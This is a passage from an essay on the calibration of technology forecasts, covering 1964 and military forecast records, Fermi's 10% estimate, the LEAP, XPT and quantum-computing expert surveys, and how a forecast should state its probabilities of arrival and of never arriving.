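| Forecast | Median in 1964 | Arrived by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | Yes |
| Worldwide commercial transport by rocket | 2000 | No |
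| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2020 | Partly: implants let paralysed people control computers |
| Control of gravity | 2100 or earlier | No |
| Education by recording information on the brain | 2600 | No |
| Telepathy in communications | 2600 or later | No |
| Military force on the Moon | never | No |
| Spaceship driven by nuclear explosions, as in Project Orion | never | No |

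The space panel's chart also appears to be in order of median date. If so, the five items listed after the Moon force must also have had medians of "never". They include Orion, pills that protect people against radiation, and a fleet of warships orbiting the Sun. None of the six has arrived, and neither have the three breakthroughs that the science panel placed in 2600 or later. The third of those was a long coma used as a form of time travel.

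None of the nine items the panels doubted most had arrived by 2026, which supports their doubts, but nine is a small sample. If each had independently had a 28% chance of arriving by then, there would still have been a 5% chance that none did. And 62 years without a Moon force can't show that there will never be one.

Some doubts did turn out to be wrong. The minority of the science panel who doubted that doctors would correct hereditary defects had assumed that treatment would have to reach the embryo, but doctors now treat some inherited diseases by altering cells taken from a patient's blood or bone marrow. The last of the automation panel's 25 items was centralised, possibly random, wiretapping. Governments have arguably brought this about by intercepting communications in bulk, and its arrival depended at least as much on them as on machines.

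The space panel also got the order of some events wrong, at least if an unmanned flight past Pluto counts. It expected a "Pluto fly-by" only after a permanent base on Mars and a manned landing on Jupiter's moons. A NASA probe passed Pluto in 2015, and no human has yet reached Mars.

### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates a larger set of forecasts. It covers 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to assess, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any country had a tested and qualified system, even if no army was using it. The average score was 0.76.

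Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Kott and Perconti note a similar pattern in Albright's study of forecasts made in 1967 for 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were.

The 0.76 doesn't measure calibration, because Kott and Perconti removed qualifications that many of the original forecasts included. "It is possible, if research succeeds, that this will be available by 2020" became "this will be available by 2020", so nobody can now tell whether the writers were overconfident. The figure can still be used to estimate how much false certainty would have worsened a forecaster's score. If 76% of such forecasts come true, someone who gives each one a probability of 100% will have an average Brier score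 of 0.24, while someone who gives each one 76% will score 0.18.

By a second, more generous measure in the paper, Kott and Perconti count 72 of the 81 forecasts (89%) as correct because they pointed to research areas that had made significant advances and were still active. This measure may be useful to a research manager. But a forecast about a technology that is always 20 years away could meet it indefinitely, as long as the research kept advancing, so we can learn little from the 89% about whether or when the technologies arrived.

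Few of the forecasts predict that something won't happen. Two that do are in the category of weapons aimed directly at a visible target. One predicts that laser weapons won't be available on ground or air platforms, and the other predicts the same of electromagnetic guns. Two other forecasts in the category contradict these by predicting a laser on a combat aircraft and an electromagnetic gun on a gunship, so at most seven of the category's nine forecasts could have been entirely right. This may partly explain why the category had the lowest average, 0.50.

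Other studies report much worse results, partly because they use stricter criteria. Kott and Perconti cite work by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast failed if the technology came in year 12. The invented technology has only a 13% chance of arriving between years 14 and 26, so a forecaster who knew its probabilities perfectly and predicted 20 years, the average wait if it arrives, would do about as badly as the forecasters in that study.

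Kott and Perconti also describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente that deliberately included negative forecasts. In 1981, it set out 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. This is the right design for testing doubts about whether something will arrive, but the sample is small, and Kott and Perconti don't report how many of the five errors were events that had been predicted not to occur.

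### Fermi's 10%

In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". Asked what he meant, he said 10%. He oversaw the first controlled chain reaction less than four years later. He seems to have put 90% on "impossible", which gives him a Brier score of 0.81, the same as Erin's.

The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have used such cases to argue that even leading experts can badly misjudge whether a technology is near. Critics reply that 10% is not a dismissal. If Fermi was well calibrated, one in ten of the things he considered 10% likely should have happened, and this may have been one of them. On this view, the main fault was the phrase "remote possibility", which most people would take to mean far less than 10%.

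Defenders of the example answer that Fermi's exact number hardly matters. Whether a chain reaction was possible was already a fact about uranium, but the evidence to settle the question did not yet exist, and Fermi, one of the people best placed to know, thought it probably wasn't possible. They add that a reasonable estimate expressed in misleading words leaves the public no better informed than a bad estimate. But misleading wording is easier to fix than missing evidence, because someone could have asked Fermi for a number.

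The critics' point about calibration seems right, since a single event can't show that 10% was a bad estimate, or a good one. The case is also famous because the unlikely thing happened. Suppose experts correctly gave each of 100 technologies a 10% chance of arriving. About ten would arrive, and a historian who wrote only about surprising inventions would find the experts' doubts about those ten and overlook the roughly 90 technologies that never arrived.

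Still, hand-picked examples can be somewhat informative if they come from a small group. One participant in the debate suggested imagining a list of the 100 most important technologies that includes nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. If both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of the list did, even if someone picked those two because they were surprising. This gives a minimum rate for such surprises, but it doesn't show how often doubters are right.

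### Can these records calibrate a chance of "never"?

To check whether a stated 40% chance of "never" is reasonable, a researcher would want many past technologies that were given the same 40%, and a count of how many never arrived. None of these records comes close to providing this. The 1964 charts give dates instead of probabilities, Kott and Perconti's forecasts lost their qualifications, and Fermi's 10% is a single case.

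Selection is a more serious obstacle, because people mostly forecast technologies they expect. Kott and Perconti looked for predictions specific enough to check, and almost all of these predicted that something would exist. They acknowledge that they didn't analyse technologies that arrived unpredicted. Gordon and Helmer left out weapons that most of their panel doubted, which removed some of the best evidence for testing whether such doubts were right. A success rate of 76% for technologies that military writers expected within 30 years can't simply be applied to one that many physicists think impossible.

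Japan's national technology surveys, which began in the 1970s and which NISTEP now runs, could offer a better test because they cover hundreds of topics at a time. Where the form allowed experts to answer "will not be realised", the most useful count would group topics by the share of experts who chose that answer and show how many in each group were realised. An overall count mixes topics that nearly everyone expected with topics that many experts ruled out. Even the grouped count would test the share of experts who doubted a topic, which is not the same as the probability that it will never be realised.

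Arrivals also limit the share of technologies that can turn out to be "never", but those that haven't arrived may still do so. Suppose experts give each of 100 technologies a 40% chance of never arriving. If 75 have arrived after 60 years, at most 25 never will, and the experts were probably too pessimistic. If only 40 have arrived, the other 60 may be impossible, abandoned or late, so the share that never arrives could be anywhere from zero to 60%. By the same reasoning, at most about a quarter of the technologies in Kott and Perconti's list will never exist, and the share could be close to zero.

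The probability that a technology will arrive by a given date is much easier to check. If forecasters give 100 independent technologies a 10% chance each of arriving within 20 years, about ten should arrive, and the count will usually be within about three of that. Twenty arrivals would be strong evidence that the forecasters' probabilities were too low.

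## What should a published forecast state?

A published summary can give readers the wrong date if it drops the condition or changes the event, even when the survey's questions were good. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast for AGI, from the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. The institute published nearly everything a reader needs, but its heading is much less clear than the text below it.

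### The LEAP forecast for AGI

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance of agreement at 80%. Assuming the panel does agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% gives the unconditional forecast.

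| By | Conditional on agreement before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That year must lie between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation between those points gives about 2057.

The heading above these results includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Most readers would take this to mean a 50% chance by 2050, which is 10 percentage points too high. Equivalently, they would put the median date about seven years too early. The error is modest only because the median expert gave agreement an 80% chance, which is fairly close to 100%. If that chance had been 55% and the dates the same, this part of the heading could have stayed the same, but the unconditional probability for 2050 would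 have been under 28%.

The same report gives another date without a chance of "never", but this omission matters much less. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. During the survey, METR added a model that already had that success rate on tasks of about three hours, so few panelists can have thought eight hours unattainable. When p is close to 100%, leaving it out makes little difference. For the invented technology, a p of 95% would put the unconditional median only one year after the conditional one.

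The converted AGI figures are approximate because they are products of separate medians. The remaining 20% covers more than futures in which AGI never arrives. It also includes futures in which the panel doesn't agree that AGI exists until 2100 or later, and futures in which AGI exists but most of the panel never accepts that it does.

Readers also need to know what the panel would be agreeing about, but the report describes AGI in two ways. The main text describes a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Someone could reasonably expect the two systems to arrive years apart.

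### When a panel's opinion stands in for the event

LEAP's panelists forecast each other's opinions because the institute can score those forecasts. People may still disagree about whether AGI exists after it has supposedly arrived, but the institute can count how many panelists think it does. However, a publication can misreport a forecast of the panel's opinion as a forecast of the event itself, as happened with a question from LEAP's first wave.

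In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. The survey had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of panelists, not a probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compares this to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, her chance of winning is not 55% and may be 70% or 90%.

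titotal, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, worked through the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. In a slightly simplified version of titotal's example, she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it if it isn't. The average share is then

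0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

LEAP scored the answers by squared error, so her best answer was the average, 35%. Under absolute error, it would have been the median, 20%, and neither number is her probability of rapid progress.

Working back from the published 23% to the chance that experts gave rapid progress is just as hard. If an expert expected the panel to be unanimous and right, her answer of 23% would mean a 23% chance. If she expected the shares in the example, it would mean about 5%, because 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 20% is also about 23%. Both calculations assume that she understood the question. With its descriptions of the scenarios, it ran to three and a half pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted to misreading it. Because the institute's own researchers described the question one way in the text of their report and another way in a footnote, titotal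 suspects that many others misread it too.

The published results also left out the words "best match". The panelists had to choose one of three scenarios, so "rapid" meant only that the world would resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two. An expert could predict many votes for "rapid" without expecting the prize-worthy novels. One of the report's authors agreed that the qualifier should have appeared with the results.

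Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, who worked on the institute's report, defended the question itself. They told titotal that they wanted to be able to check the panel's accuracy, and that nobody could objectively score a direct question about progress. Karger added that a stubborn person might call progress rapid whatever happened, yet still predict accurately what his peers would say. He also said that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and that this question had no large effect on them. titotal accepted that last point. In December the institute corrected the wording to state that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress has been rapid.

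titotal recommended asking for the probability of rapid progress directly and adding a question about the panel that the institute could score. This seems right. Readers mostly want to know what experts think will happen, and a forecast of a vote can't tell them unless they also know how much the experts trust the voters.

The wave 8 question about AGI is an improvement, because it is about an event that either happens or doesn't, namely more than half of the panel agreeing. But an expert's answer still depends on her opinion of the panel. Suppose she thinks it would recognise AGI in 90% of the futures where AGI arrives before 2100, and would wrongly announce it in 20% of the others. If she gives agreement an 80% chance, she must give AGI itself about 86%. An unreliable panel therefore lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. The panel may also take years to recognise AGI after it arrives.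 The institute's heading leaves out both the panel and its agreement, a similar but smaller omission than the one in 2025.

### Probabilities by fixed dates

Other surveys publish the probability of arrival by several dates, a format worth copying because readers can use it without any conversion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. One question asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI existed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers, which are now of historical interest.

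| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

In the table, the two groups were 25 percentage points apart for 2050 but only about 10 apart for 2100, so most of their disagreement was about timing. Their medians alone would not have shown this.

Another XPT question was when "advanced AI" would arrive, which the tournament defined by four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which the AI passes for human. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. This range fits two readings. If the superforecasters included futures in which advanced AI never arrives, they gave at most a 5% chance that it would arrive after 2120 or not at all. That chance may have been much higher if they assumed it would arrive.

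Stating probabilities by fixed dates also makes contradictions easier to find. After the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so a consistent person's second probability can't be lower than their first. If the same 78 people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves. They probably didn't notice because the first question used the label "transformative AI" and the second mentioned only economic growth.

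Changing the event made a much larger difference. The same follow-up survey included a direct question about AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Interpolating linearly between the tournament's figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a 42% chance that Bostrom would have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The follow-up had more superforecasters and did not reward accuracy, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Still, a reader who saw only "AGI by 2070" beside each number could not explain the gap.

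Mosca and Piani's latest survey on quantum computers, the 2025 edition, also uses fixed periods. Its headline is a 28–49% chance that a code-breaking machine will exist within 10 years. The experts choose from seven options such as "unlikely" and "likely", each of which stands for a range of probabilities. "About 50%", for example, covers 30% to 70%. The 28% is the average if every expert meant the bottom of the range they chose, and the 49% is the average if every expert meant the top. The headline range is therefore neither a confidence interval nor the range of the experts' opinions.

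The experts disagree far more than the headline suggests. Mosca and Piani's counts for the 2024 edition show that four of the 32 experts gave less than a 1% chance of such a machine within 10 years, and two gave more than 95%. The longest period on the form was 30 years, and averaging the answers for it in the same way gives 77–92%. The remaining 8–23% is the chance that the machine takes more than 30 years or never arrives, which the form didn't list as an option.

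One respondent explained why their estimates never went above 50%. They expected that in 20 to 25 years engineers would either have built the machine or have understood what prevents it. Their curve levels off at about 50%, and most of the remaining probability is presumably that the machine will never be built, rather than that it will be built later. The explanation is more informative than any of the averages because it shows where the curve levels off and when it should do so.

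A survey that asks about periods instead of calendar dates can exaggerate changes of opinion. The 10-year figure rose from 19–34% in the 2024 edition to 28–49% in the next one, but the later edition's 10-year period also ended later. In the 2024 answers, the average rose by about four to six percentage points a year between year 10 and year 15. If the surveys were a year apart, the 10-year figure would have risen by about that much, roughly two fifths of the actual increase, even if no expert had changed their mind about any calendar date. The number of experts also fell from 32 to 26, so some of the remaining increase may reflect who answered. In their full report, Mosca and Piani account for the shift in dates by also plotting the editions against calendar years, but they still give the headline figure as "within 10 years".

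### Which figures suit which decisions?

Mosca and Piani give a rule for deciding when to replace today's encryption. An organisation adds the years it needs to replace its systems to the years its data must stay secret. If the total is longer than the wait for a code-breaking quantum computer, the organisation is already late, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists.

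The rule treats the time until the technology arrives as known, but nobody knows it. The organisation should instead add the time it needs to replace its systems to the time its data must then stay secret, and look up the unconditional probability of arrival within that total. If each period is five years, the chance that this is too slow is 28–49%, according to the latest survey. Ivezic argues that the width of this range makes no practical difference, because no competent risk manager would accept even 28%.

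Safety deadlines generally depend on early unconditional quantiles. Suppose a government agency is writing safety rules for the invented technology and will accept a 10% chance that the technology arrives before the rules are ready. The agency then has 3.6 years. If it took until the conditional median of 14 years, the chance of being late would be 30%, and if it took until the unconditional median of 36 years, the chance would be 50%.

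Working to the *conditional* 10% date, 2.1 years, would be safer but would waste some of the available time, and rushing has its own risks. Mosca and Piani warn that organisations that rush to replace their encryption may introduce new weaknesses, which attackers could exploit with ordinary computers.

A research funder needs p and the conditional dates separately. The forecaster for the invented technology and her colleague, who is certain of arrival but expects an average wait of 39 years, both give a 30% chance of arrival by year 14, but they should advise the funder differently. If doubling the budget doubled the yearly chance of success, it would raise the first forecaster's probability of arrival by year 50 from 55% to 60%, and her colleague's from 72% to 92%. More money can't raise the first forecaster's probability above 60%. She should be more interested in a cheap experiment that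 shows whether the technology is possible, which would be worthless to her colleague because he is already certain that it is.

Investors care how much they will be paid and how soon. At a continuous discount rate r, a payment t years away is worth e^(−rt) of its face value today, and it is worth zero if the technology never arrives. The expected discounted value is therefore finite even when the mean wait is infinite.

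For an exponential wait, the expected value today of a prize paid on arrival is

p × λ/(λ + r),

where λ is one divided by the average wait. With a 5% discount rate, the invented technology gives 0.6 × 0.05/(0.05 + 0.05), or 0.30 of the prize. An investor who treated the unconditional median as a certain date, and discounted the prize over 36 years, would get only 0.17. She would be ignoring the early arrivals, which contribute most of the value.

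| Discount rate | p = 60%, average wait 20 years | p = 100%, average wait 39 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.43 of the prize | 0.56 of the prize |
| 5% | 0.30 of the prize | 0.34 of the prize |
| 10% | 0.20 of the prize | 0.20 of the prize |

A patient investor therefore cares a great deal whether the technology will ever arrive, while an impatient one cares mostly about the next decade or two, for which the two forecasters nearly agree. Investors use different discount rates, so a single discounted value in a published forecast wouldn't be useful to all of them. The forecast should include enough of the curve for investors to calculate their own.

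The chance that the technology never arrives also affects an investor's costs. If she has to pay $1 million a year until it arrives, and forever if it doesn't, the present value of her expected costs is $14 million at a 5% discount rate. Of this, $8 million comes from the possibility that it never arrives. The prize would have to be about $47 million for her to break even. A sensible investor would reduce the prize she needs by giving up at some point. To decide when, she would need to know how p falls as the years pass.

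### One headline number or several?

Adamczewski argues for publishing a single number because readers will remember only one anyway. If the forecasters don't choose it, a journalist will. More numbers also create more opportunities for mistakes. Ivezic, who knows the quantum surveys well, writes that the lower 10-year estimate doubled in a year, from 14% to 28%. The Mosca and Piani summary for 2024 gives the earlier figure as 19%. The mistake may have come from the summary's higher estimate for five years, which is 14%.

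A forecast should give its probability as a number, because words can be misleading. In the survey that followed the XPT, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070. Yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", which meant by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference. Similarly, the experts behind a claim like "Experts expect AGI by 2050" could include some who give it less than a 50% chance by then.

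Publishing several numbers is useful because no single one can meet the needs of the agency, the funder and the investor. It also lets readers check the figures against each other, as they could with the two XPT answers about economic growth.

When a forecast includes several numbers, the best headline is the unconditional probability that the technology will arrive by a fixed calendar date, because that number keeps its meaning when quoted alone. "A 40% chance by 2050" already allows for the possibility that the technology never arrives, whereas a reader who sees only "2050" can't tell whether the date assumes the technology will arrive.

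Forecasters could still slant the headline by their choice of date. From the same LEAP answers, one writer could report a 20% chance by 2039 and another a 60% chance by 2065, which would leave readers with very different impressions. Researchers should therefore choose the date before they see the answers and keep it in later editions. If there is room, a headline with both a near and a far date is better still.

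### A model statement

For the invented technology, the forecaster could publish the following.

> As of January 1, 2027, I give this technology a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, 43% by the end of 2051 and 55% by the end of 2076. I give it a 5% chance of arriving after 2076 and a 40% chance of never arriving. *If* it arrives by the end of 2076, it has a 25% chance of arriving by 2032, 50% by 2039 and 75% by 2050. "Arrival" means the first public demonstration of a working machine. I have counted every future, including those with wars, bans and funding cuts. "Never" covers physical impossibility, excessive cost, a permanent ban and a catastrophe that ends the work.

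The statement takes about 100 words. The agency can estimate its deadline from the first paragraph, the funder can find p and the conditional dates, and the investor can draw a rough curve and apply her own discount rate. If the forecaster had assumed steady funding, she would say so in the first sentence, so that anyone who copied the probabilities would probably copy the assumption too. If she didn't want to estimate the chance of arrival after 2076, she could write that the remaining 45% covers both "later" and "never".

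A survey also has to state how many people answered, how the researchers combined the answers and how widely opinions differed. It should say whether a range such as 28–49% shows disagreement between experts, uncertainty about the average or, as in the quantum survey, the width of the ranges offered as answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute could report its AGI result in the same way:

> The median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's date for a 50% chance of agreement is 2050. Combining the 80% with the median dates that assume agreement before 2100 gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 20% chance of no agreement before 2100 includes both agreement in 2100 or later and no agreement at all, even if AGI exists.

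The institute could drop the word "roughly" once it had calculated the probabilities from each expert's own answers. A heading must be much shorter, but "Experts give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, according to a forecast of the panel's own verdict" is only a little longer than the original. In wave 8, the institute also asked panelists what might block AGI by 2040. Asking the same about 2100 would help readers understand what the experts had in mind when they gave a 20% chance that the panel would not agree by then that AGI had arrived.
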